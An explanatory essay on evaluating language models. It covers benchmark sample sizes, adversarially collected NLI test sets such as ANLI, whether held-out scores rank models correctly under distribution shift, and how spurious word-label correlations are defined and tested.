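A benchmark needs enough items to detect any meaningful difference between models, and those differences shrink as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes one error in twenty, as does going from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as much data.

The reason is that the required number of items grows with the inverse square of the gap. Researchers usually test both models on the same items, so only the items that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Let $d$ be the share of such items and $\Delta$ the gap in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

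$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

items. With $d = 0.05$ and a gap of one point, that is about 3,900, which fits Bowman and Dahl's estimate of a few thousand. A gap of 0.1 points is a tenth as large, so $n$ is a hundred times as large if $d$ stays the same.

In this example, however, $d$ has to fall, because models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can differ on at most 3.9% of items. At that maximum, the test needs about 306,000 items, 78 times as many. If $d$ falls in proportion to the error rate, to 0.5%, the test needs about 39,000 items, ten times as many. The hundredfold figure is therefore best treated as a high estimate, though even 39,000 items is nearly four times the size of SNLI's test set.

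Bowman and Dahl estimate that a test of 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even if each label took only 45 seconds. They would weigh that against the research time and computing wasted because nobody can measure progress.

### Disincentives for biased models

Between two equally capable models, a benchmark should favor the one without harmful social biases. Many do the opposite, because text written by people contains stereotypes and a model can gain points by reproducing them. For example, a model might associate "lawyer" more closely with "Scott" than with "Keisha".

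No list of biases will satisfy everyone. Caste affects some hiring decisions in the United States as well as in India, but a researcher who doesn't specialize in bias could easily overlook it. Bowman and Dahl therefore suggest running separate expert-written tests for particular biases alongside the main benchmark, so for this purpose at least, they accept tests outside the training distribution.

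Getting researchers to report the results may be harder than writing the tests. SuperGLUE makes users run a test of gender bias before they can see their other scores, but most papers that report SuperGLUE scores leave that result out.

### How adversarial collection works

Bowman and Dahl mainly criticize adversarial filtering, in which benchmark builders keep only items that one or more models get wrong. A program may select these items from an existing dataset, or people may write new ones while trying to fool a model.

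*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the second method to build the dataset ANLI. A crowdworker received a short passage and a label, such as entailment, and wrote a hypothesis to fit them. The model then predicted the label. If the prediction was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the model might have failed, and two other people checked the label. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded items on which the writer and checkers still disagreed.

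One passage reported the assassination of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García. A worker wrote that another individual "laid waste to" the journalist, which the passage entails, but the model answered "neutral". The worker guessed that the model hadn't recognized the idiom.

After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data and asked workers to fool it. The training sets include items the model got right, but the test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

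| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Share of items that were confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

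Nie and colleagues also kept every item from some workers out of the training data, a precaution that SNLI and MultiNLI lack. RoBERTa, trained on all the training data, scored 49.7% on those workers' items and 53.7% on the whole test set, a difference the team considers negligible.

ANLI's hypotheses still contain cues to the correct label. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, where guessing would get 33.3%. With the premises it scored only 48.9% and 44.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the items. The gap also supports Bowman and Dahl's point that a hard test isn't necessarily a valid one, since most of the model's gain over guessing didn't require the premise.

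Several members of the ANLI team later built a public platform for such collection, described in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The platform began with NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Across the four tasks, confirmed model errors made up between 33% and 44% of the items collected. Kiela and colleagues argue that a system's worst-case performance matters more than its average performance when people rely on it in critical settings. They also propose measuring a model's quality by how often people can fool it.

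An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues hope that adversarial datasets will last long enough to justify the price.

### Different without being better

Suppose models A and B each get 10% of items wrong, and their errors are independent. If a researcher builds a test entirely from items A got wrong, A scores 0% by construction. B is no more likely to fail on these items than on any others, so it scores about 90%. A test built from B's errors would reverse the result, although the two models are equally accurate.

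Now add model C, which gets only 5% of items wrong, all of them items that A also gets wrong.

| Model | All items | Test made of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 90% |
| C | 95% | 50% |

C makes half as many errors as B but scores 40 points lower. This illustrates Bowman and Dahl's main worry about adversarial tests, that a developer can climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the adversary's, even if it makes just as many. A developer might try to do this by pretraining a model only on text that the adversary didn't see in its own pretraining.

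Something similar happened with ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI and compared them on each round.

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 (written to fool BERT) | Round 2 (RoBERTa) | Round 3 (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scored four points higher than BERT on MultiNLI and far higher on round 1, but it scored lower than BERT on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa. BERT still scored below chance on those two rounds.

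Adversarial filtering can also remove whole areas of a task from the test. If the adversary already handles passives well, the test will include few of them, and a later model that handles them badly will lose few points. Kiela and colleagues recommend also testing models on every earlier round and on good static datasets. *Dynaboard* (2021), a scoring system for Dynabench, did this for NLI by combining SNLI, MultiNLI and the first three rounds of ANLI. That restores much of the lost coverage, but the adversarial part of the score still depends on which model was the adversary. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models as adversaries, but concede that they can't guarantee a fair test of models that don't exist yet.

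### What a low score means

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, also argues that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Any imperfect model scores zero on a test made of its own errors, and a careful person could too. Someone who reads 5% of items differently from the majority, for good reasons, would get every item wrong on a test made of that 5%. Bowman criticizes papers that cite ANLI results as proof that language models ignore negation.

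The argument about people applies less to ANLI, because other people had to confirm each test label. An expert who reviewed 500 items from each round judged only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. But the argument about models holds even if every label is correct. Bowman treats using such tests to compare models as a separate question.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, examined whether adversarially filtered test sets are fair. They used AFLite, a program that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, removes the items these classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process. They filtered four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 models on each filtered dataset.

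Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none passed 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. The ranking of models also changed from one adversary to another. All but the weakest models fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. Some of the reshuffling is noise, since a few items can change the order when every score is close to chance, but noise doesn't explain why models consistently ranked lower on tests filtered with their own pretrained model.

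Filtering also disproportionately kept items on which annotators disagreed, especially when the adversary was stronger. Comparisons between models therefore came to depend on the most disputed labels, which works against Bowman and Dahl's second criterion.

Results on ANLI were similar but less conclusive. Most models scored around chance on rounds 2 and 3, while RoBERTa, the adversary for those rounds, scored well below chance. The largest versions of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored above chance. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for human writers, so Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about collecting examples this way.

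### The reply from the other side

These objections are much weaker against the normative tests that Linzen proposes, which don't target any particular model. Bowman and Dahl oppose those tests with their separate argument about coverage and experts' habits.

Linzen doubts that researchers can ever rid a dataset of unintended regularities, which also counts against repairing in-distribution benchmarks. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorize the pairs, and then it will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every pair of words would remove that cue, but in this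 example it would also remove everything a model could learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether realistic datasets can be balanced enough to remove spurious cues while leaving enough to learn.

Bowman and Dahl ask only for a dataset "sufficiently free" of artifacts, so this doesn't refute them. But it leaves benchmark builders without a clear stopping point. Adversarial filtering hasn't settled the matter either. On three commonsense tests built with it, models improved on the baseline scores within a year or two, from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

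The two sides agree on more than their criticisms suggest. Linzen wants research to continue on adversarial filtering as a way to limit crowdworkers' shortcuts. Bowman and Dahl would welcome occasional "adversarial competitions" that compare how hard it is to find errors in different systems. Models A and B would tie in such a competition, because participants would search for each model's own errors.

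### The criteria in 2025 and 2026

The criteria seem to have influenced checklists and audits more than they have influenced any single dataset. In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) adapted a method from educational testing into 16 questions for test designers. They treat a test score as evidence about a specified skill under specified conditions, not as a definition of understanding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks, testing whether tests of the same ability agree with one another and whether tests of different abilities give different results.

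Common practice still falls well short of the criteria. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so most gave readers no way to tell a real gain from luck.

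Incorrect labels remain a problem even on prestigious tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduces a set of very difficult academic questions, cites an audit by the research organization FutureHouse. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well 60 benchmarks still separate the best models. It rates 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores are too close together to distinguish reliably. Larger test sets were less saturated, as Bowman and Dahl would predict, but this is partly built into the measure, which assumes that scores on larger test sets are less noisy. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of test items, so it treats a benchmark with 10,000 items as if it had 100. Such a benchmark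 counts as highly saturated if its first and fifth models score around 90% and are 2.5 points apart, even though a standard significance test would easily detect that gap.

Expert-curated benchmarks also held up better than others of similar age, which is some evidence for Linzen's preference. Hidden test sets gave no visible protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

Adversarial methods remain in use. ANLI outlasted many benchmarks of its time. *Lost in Inference* found in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B still scored below 70% on round 3, although it tested only base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. *The ROI of Small Examples* (November 2026), a study of prompting, still uses round 3 as a test task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, has one part limited to questions that every model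 in a group of open-weight models had got wrong. If Phang and colleagues' findings carry over, close relatives of those models are at a disadvantage on that part.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight leading models through a competition that scored them both on solving hard questions and on writing hard but solvable questions for one another. An answer counted as correct if no opponent could convincingly show that it was wrong. The rankings were stable and agreed with other measures of ability, but all the questions were mathematical. An opponent can point to a faulty step in a proof more easily than it can settle a question about what a word means, such as whether a burrito is a sandwich.

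## The case that held-out scores still rank models correctly

Many people who read a leaderboard only want to know which of two models is better, so a test that inflates every model's score about equally does them little harm. The main evidence that held-out tests inflate scores roughly evenly comes from Miller and colleagues, who built new test sets for SQuAD, the Wikipedia reading test, and ran over 100 leaderboard models on them.

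### Four new SQuAD tests

The team copied SQuAD's original procedure as closely as they could. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the original interface, instructions and hourly pay (adjusted for inflation). For the other three tests, the team changed only the source of the text, to New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

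Each model ran exactly as its developers had submitted it. To compare the models with humans, the researchers did 500 practice questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test themselves.

| New test | Questions | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, people | Slope of fitted line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
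| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The last two columns describe a line fitted to a plot of the models' new scores against their SQuAD scores. The slope is the gain on the new test for each point gained on SQuAD, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

By 2020, researchers had spent almost four years improving models against the same SQuAD test set. If that had inflated the scores, the latest and best models should have gained the most, and the plot of new Wikipedia test scores against original scores would flatten out at the top. The plot was straight, though its slope of 0.92 means that better models lost slightly more. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while an older model, AllenNLP BiDAF, lost 0.7. But people also lost 2.7 points, and tuning on the test set can't explain their drop.

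### Lower scores, similar order

XLNet matched the human score of 95.1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 while people scored 92.1. Its SQuAD score therefore overstated how well it would read product reviews. Harder questions can't explain most of XLNet's drop, since people lost only three points. Miller and colleagues also compared answer types, sentence structure and required reasoning, but none of these explained much of the drop.

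The models mostly kept their order. On Amazon reviews, the model in 8th place stayed 8th, the one in 67th moved to 65th, and the one in 93rd moved to 95th. Better models also lost fewer points. BERT-Large fell by 11.9 points and AllenNLP BiDAF by 21.0, so a gain on SQuAD usually came with a larger gain on the reviews.

The ranking was less reliable among the top models. XLNet led a variant called XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 4.0 on Amazon, where XLNet fell from first place to fifth. On New York Times articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points, while the average model lost 3.8. A high $R^2$ across models of very different quality is weak evidence that the test ranks models with similar scores correctly, and those are the comparisons developers care about most.

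Some models also did better than their SQuAD scores predicted. Delphi, trained on five other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon. Many other models with the same extra data scored close to what their SQuAD scores predicted.

### Images and other reading tests

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in image recognition, using more than 3,000 trained models. Existing theory limited how far a model's accuracy could change between two distributions, but within those limits almost any ordering was possible. The team found remarkably straight lines once they had rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

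$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + \beta$$

If the slope $\alpha$ is positive and every model lies exactly on the line, the two tests rank the models identically, however low the new scores are. Across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, and on a later re-creation of its test set, $R^2$ was 0.995. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

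Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on new data for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides in which a model must detect tumors. The new test slides came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, asked whether a method that helps on one reading benchmark also helps on others. They trained 20 methods separately on each of 32 benchmarks and tested each one on that benchmark's own held-out items. They compared benchmarks using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of method pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. SQuAD and NewsQA, a benchmark of questions about news articles, had a $\tau$ of 0.87, which means they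 ranked about 94% of pairs in the same order. The lowest $\tau$ among the six benchmarks written by people was 0.69, or about 85% of pairs.

These results are reassuring for people who develop methods. They are weaker evidence of how a trained model handles unfamiliar items, because every method had the chance to learn each benchmark's own cues.

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark that required no understanding of language. Each passage was 150 random words, and each question was a garbled copy of the words around the answer, with some words missing, out of order or replaced by related words. The benchmark ranked methods without pretraining in much the same order as SQuAD did. Two tests can therefore rank models similarly just because both reward matching words in the question to words in the passage. The agreement was much weaker for pretrained models, so SQuAD's ranking of those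 must reflect something else as well.

### Why the order tends to hold

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the straight lines with two conditions. Stronger models must correctly classify nearly every item that weaker models do, and the mix of items in the new test must not differ too much from that in the original.

For two models, let $u$ be the share of items that only the stronger model gets right, and $v$ the share that only the weaker one gets right. The stronger model leads by $u - v$. On a new test these shares become $u'$ and $v'$, and the order reverses if $v'$ is larger than $u'$.

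Both conditions held for ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos. Mania and Sra compared every pair among 66 models and found that $v$ was always below 9%, and below 5% for three-quarters of the pairs. They also took the models three at a time and grouped the photos by which of the three labeled them correctly. On a re-created ImageNet test, the share of photos in any group fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from a small allowance for rare groups. Within those limits, the ratio $v/u$ can at most double, since $1.38/0.69 = 2$. A model should therefore keep its lead if $u$ is more than twice $v$, unless the two scores are so close that the small allowance matters.

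In one of Mania and Sra's examples, two models have accuracies of 60% and 70% and make errors independently, so $v$ is 18% and $u$ is 28%. A change in the mix of items no larger than the one Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet can reverse their ranking, giving the weaker model 64.6% and the stronger one 57.3%.

### What a rebuilt test leaves unchanged

Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the text so that they could attribute any drop in scores to that change. As a result, all four new tests probably still contain cues from the way the questions were written. SQuAD's questions tend to share many words with the sentence containing the answer, as Liu and colleagues note, and the workers on the new tests wrote theirs in the same way. A model that looks for the best-matching sentence would keep its advantage on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Amazon, and no one could tell from its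 scores how it found the answers.

So the replication is strong evidence that developers had not overfitted to particular test questions, but it is weak evidence against Linzen's worry, because it never made the suspected cues less useful. MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres didn't make them less useful either.

### When the order reverses

A new test that makes a cue misleading can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier worked example. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen even in linear regression. If the relation between a cue and the answer changes enough, giving the model that cue reduces its error on familiar data and increases it on new data.

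They also found reversals in practice, in the Camelyon17 tissue slides. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on slides from the new hospital. Because the differences in held-out accuracy were small, they also trained sets of models with a method that pushes each model to use different features, which made the pattern much clearer. For some networks, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

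Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of the models they chose. When the team kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared. A study that selects models for their held-out scores discards those that could show a trade-off. The same concern applies to the SQuAD replication, though Teney and colleagues don't raise it. Its models were all leaderboard entries, and few developers would submit a model that had given up SQuAD points to become more robust.

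The evidence from language tasks is mixed. In another group's published results, Teney and colleagues found a clear inverse relationship between held-out scores and scores on new tests for three NLI benchmarks, where the new tests differed sharply from the training data. They found a positive relationship for question answering, where the differences were milder. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton also found a reversal on SNLI, where training BERT partly on revised pairs raised its score on new premises but lowered it on the ordinary test.

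Teney and colleagues suggest, informally, that how well held-out scores predict scores on new data depends on how far the new data differ from the old. When the difference is small, held-out scores predict the new scores well. When it is larger, models with equal held-out scores can score very differently on the new data, or the ranking can reverse. When it is extreme, every model fails.

Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found for image classifiers in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). In one experiment, they colored handwritten digits so that the color partly predicted the label, corrupted some of the labels, and trained networks until they fitted every training item, including the mislabeled ones. They then tested the networks on digits whose color was a less reliable guide to the label. Networks with higher held-out accuracy did better on these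 new digits when few labels had been corrupted, but worse when many had.

A likely reason is that a network can memorize a mislabeled item only by using features unrelated to the task, and its answers then change when those features change. More data may not help, because a larger dataset contains more mislabeled items to memorize. In a simple simulation with wrong labels, adding data raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new distribution.

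An experiment with over 400 models trained on satellite images supports the defense of held-out scores. Spurious cues alone did not reverse the models' ranking on out-of-distribution data. The ranking reversed only when the networks had also fitted every wrong label in the training set. When training stopped before that point, models with higher held-out scores still tended to do better on that data. SNLI and MultiNLI also contain disputed labels, but a language model that makes only a few passes through the data may not memorize them.

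### Failures hidden in an average

A positive trend over a whole test can hide a reversal in part of it. Suppose 90% of the items in a new test are ordinary and the other 10% contain a misleading cue. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary items and 60% on the misleading ones, while model B, which relies more on the cue, scores 90% and 40%. Overall, B scores 85% and A scores 78%, so the test appears to confirm the held-out ranking.

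In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of this kind in widely used benchmarks. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's computer science department, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the best of them got wrong. The researchers excluded the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing misleading cues with plain difficulty.

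Searching through enough subsets will turn up some reversals by chance. A reversal is more convincing if the items in the subset have something in common, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent. Their result also weakens a common inference from *Accuracy on the Line* that harmful cues must be rare because the overall trend is so often positive.

### GLUE models on other datasets

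Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test on language in *GLUE-X*. They fine-tuned 19 models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For example, models trained on movie-review sentiment had to classify reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

Scores fell by an average of 20% of their original value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people, who saw only instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, fell from 87.1 to 80.1. The models' ranking again stayed mostly the same. By average score, 156 of the 171 pairs of models kept their order, and ELECTRA-large stayed first. T5-small moved the most, rising from 17th to 12th.

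Those averages combine very different tests. The new data for MultiNLI models included SNLI, whose hypotheses were written by the same method and contain many of the same cues. The new data for RTE, another entailment task, included HANS, where a cue should stop working, but *GLUE-X* averages HANS with a second dataset in its main results.

On the paraphrase task MRPC, models with higher held-out scores did worse on the new data. T5-small scored 71.6 on the new data and RoBERTa-large scored 65.2, although RoBERTa-large is nearly six times as large and led by 7.5 points on GLUE as a whole. Yang and colleagues suggest that having a limited number of test items might be responsible. The new tests had over 420,000 items, so if noise explains the result, most of it must come from the original MRPC scores.

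### Fake news and sarcasm

Moving a model between datasets can also reduce its accuracy to chance. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, to detect fake news in Urdu. The model had an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the first dataset. On a second dataset, half of it fake, it labeled 99.7% of the articles fake and was right 50.1% of the time. Haroon also reports an F1 of 0.005 for this test, which can't be right, since labeling every article fake would give about 0.33. A model trained on the second dataset did much better on the first, with an F1 of 0.771.

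Haroon blames article length. Fake articles in the first dataset averaged 117 words and real ones 35, while both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words in the second. A model that had learned that long articles are fake would behave just as this one did. But when Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to 50 words and retrained the model, its held-out F1 fell only to 0.922. The cut may have left some difference in length, and Haroon did not try the retrained model on the second dataset, so the length explanation is still plausible but has not been tested directly.

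The English results were just as bad. XLM-RoBERTa had a perfect held-out score on a dataset whose real articles all came from Reuters, but 50.1% accuracy on another fake-news dataset. It may have learned to recognize Reuters' style. Sarcasm detection transferred better. A model trained on forum posts had an F1 of 0.642 on tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets.

All the transfer tests used the same pretrained model, so they can't show whether a held-out test would have ranked several models correctly. They do show that a held-out score can be a poor predictor of accuracy on other data. Even a correct ranking is of little use when scores fall this far, because it hardly matters which model is best if all of them do no better than chance.

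### How to settle a particular case

A held-out ranking of two models should carry over to new inputs if the stronger model gets right nearly everything the weaker one does, and if the new inputs don't contain many more of the items that only the weaker model gets right. Anyone with both models' answers to the existing test can check the first condition by counting the items that only one model gets right, but the second depends on the new inputs.

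Several methods are meant to predict accuracy on new inputs without labeling them. One measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which often tracks their accuracy closely. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this relationship fails when the data contain a spurious correlation, because models then agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. Two models that follow the same misleading cue will make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods on images, found that they failed on datasets where a strong spurious correlation separated the groups, but not on groups without one. These methods are therefore least reliable when the data contain strong spurious correlations, which are the cases under dispute.

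Some new items still have to be labeled, though not necessarily many. Suppose that on 1,000 new items, model B alone is right on 60 and model A alone on 30. B's lead of 30 items is about three times its standard error, $\sqrt{60 + 30} \approx 9.5$, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The items should come from a different writing procedure, or they may contain the same cues as the old ones. They should also include enough cases where a suspected cue gives the wrong answer to score those separately. If B still leads on those cases, the defense has support that the SQuAD replication did not provide.

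Even then, one new test may not represent others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a way to check this using models trained on MultiNLI or SNLI. For each new test, it fits a line that predicts a model's score from its held-out score and records how far the actual score is above or below the line. It then measures whether models that beat the prediction on one test also tend to beat it on another. If they don't, a model that does better than predicted on one new test may not do so on the next.

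## Which correlations count as spurious

Everyone in this debate agrees that a model shouldn't infer from the word "nobody" alone that a hypothesis contradicts its premise. They agree much less about whether a model should treat "amazing" as a sign that a film review is positive. The word usually goes with praise, and a person who knew nothing else about a review could reasonably guess that it was positive. Anyone who wants a test in which misleading cues no longer predict the right answer has to decide whether "amazing" is one of those cues.

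### Competency problems

The strictest answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. (Gardner also led the contrast-set project.) They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. For a task with two labels, this means

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a particular word. For the three labels of NLI the figure is one third. Everything that helps to predict the label then lies in how the features combine. Gardner and colleagues argue that understanding language is a problem of this kind, so any correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious.

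The correlation between "amazing" and a positive label counts as spurious. In a random collection of film reviews, the word predicts a positive label because reviewers mostly use it when they liked the film. But a competent speaker knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after negations, and reads the rest of the sentence before deciding whether it is positive.

The definition restricts the data and doesn't require a model to ignore the word "amazing". If half the reviews containing it were negative, a model would still need to use the word's meaning, but that meaning alone would let it classify only 50% of those reviews correctly. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat single words as the simple features and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

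### Why more data doesn't remove a bias

Suppose half of all possible sentences containing some word are labeled "positive" and half "negative". A writer draws a sentence at random from all possible sentences. If it contains the word and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Gardner and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation of how habits and suggestive instructions bias a dataset, although nobody actually writes this way.

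Of the sentences drawn with this word, a share of $1/2$ are positive and stay, while $(1-r)/2$ are negative and stay. The positive share of what remains is

$$p_b = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The result is 0.5 for a writer with no bias ($r = 0$), 0.667 at $r = 0.5$, and 1 for a writer who rejects every negative sentence.

The number of sentences doesn't appear in this formula. With more data from the same writers, the observed share settles closer to 0.667, not to 0.5. Its variance over $n$ occurrences is the usual $p_b(1-p_b)/n$, which works out as

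$$\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}$$

The paper's variance formula mistakenly squares the fraction $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$, as does the conference version by Gardner and colleagues. With no bias ($r = 0$), the printed formula gives $1/(16n)$ instead of $1/(4n)$. The error is harmless because the paper's statistical test uses the correct variance.

That test asks how far the observed share $\hat{p}$ lies from the share $p_0$ expected without bias:

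$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a 1% significance level would flag about 280 of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which puts the threshold near $z = 5$. For a word with an observed share of 0.667, $z$ is about 1.8 after 30 occurrences and 5.8 after 300, so the test would flag it only after 300, although the writers' bias is the same in both cases.

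The paper's claim that datasets "increasingly deviate from competency problems" as they grow needs careful reading, because the bias stays the same size and becomes easier to detect in a larger dataset.

Hiring more writers can weaken correlations that come from individual writers' habits. If one writer tends to use a word in positive sentences and another tends to use it in negative ones, the two habits partly cancel out. Correlations from habits that all the writers share remain, including habits they pick up from the same instructions.

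### What the test found

The test flagged many more words in SNLI than earlier researchers had found with pointwise mutual information, which measures only the strength of the association and so picks out words like "nobody". The $z$-test also catches common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. A word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time to cross the threshold, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The words with the highest $z$ for neutral hypotheses are "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose.

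A statistically significant correlation between a word and a label can still be too small to matter. If a word appears with one label 36% of the time, always guessing that label when the word appears beats chance by less than three percentage points. Many small correlations could add up, though, so Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models had learned them.

They gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. In ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, the high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the entailment task RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much training data.

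The experiment shows that the models learned which label each word tends to appear with, but not how much they rely on these correlations in ordinary sentences. A one-word input has no right answer, so a model that must still assign probabilities might reasonably base them on how often the word appeared with each label in training. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that models may treat the same words differently in context.

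They also ran the test on the parsing problem from the contrast-set study, where a phrase like "with great urgency" attaches to either a verb or a noun. The features were verb-preposition pairs. Many of the pairs in the contrast set were at or near the significance line, which could explain why the parser did so badly on edited sentences. But one of the strongest correlations was for "have" and "of", which they exempt in a footnote. In modern English "of" almost never attaches to "have", so the correlation reflects a rule of grammar. The exemption is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English that isn't part of the test, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every simple correlation is spurious.

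### How often an edit should change the label

Under the same model of bias, editing items by hand removes a word's correlation with the label if the edits keep the word and reverse the label half the time. Suppose a word appears with the positive label 66.7% of the time. If an editor keeps the word but reverses every label, the share falls to 33.3%, and the word becomes an equally strong cue for the negative label. If the edits reverse the label half the time, the share becomes 50%.

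Gardner and colleagues compared two of the contrast sets. For the median word in BoolQ's yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer a little under half the time, and almost no words in the edited questions were significantly associated with an answer. In the IMDb film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words significantly associated with a label as the originals did. This fits the earlier finding that a word-counting classifier trained on revised reviews did poorly on the originals.

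The proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the label changes. No human editor could meet that condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer the rule only as guidance.

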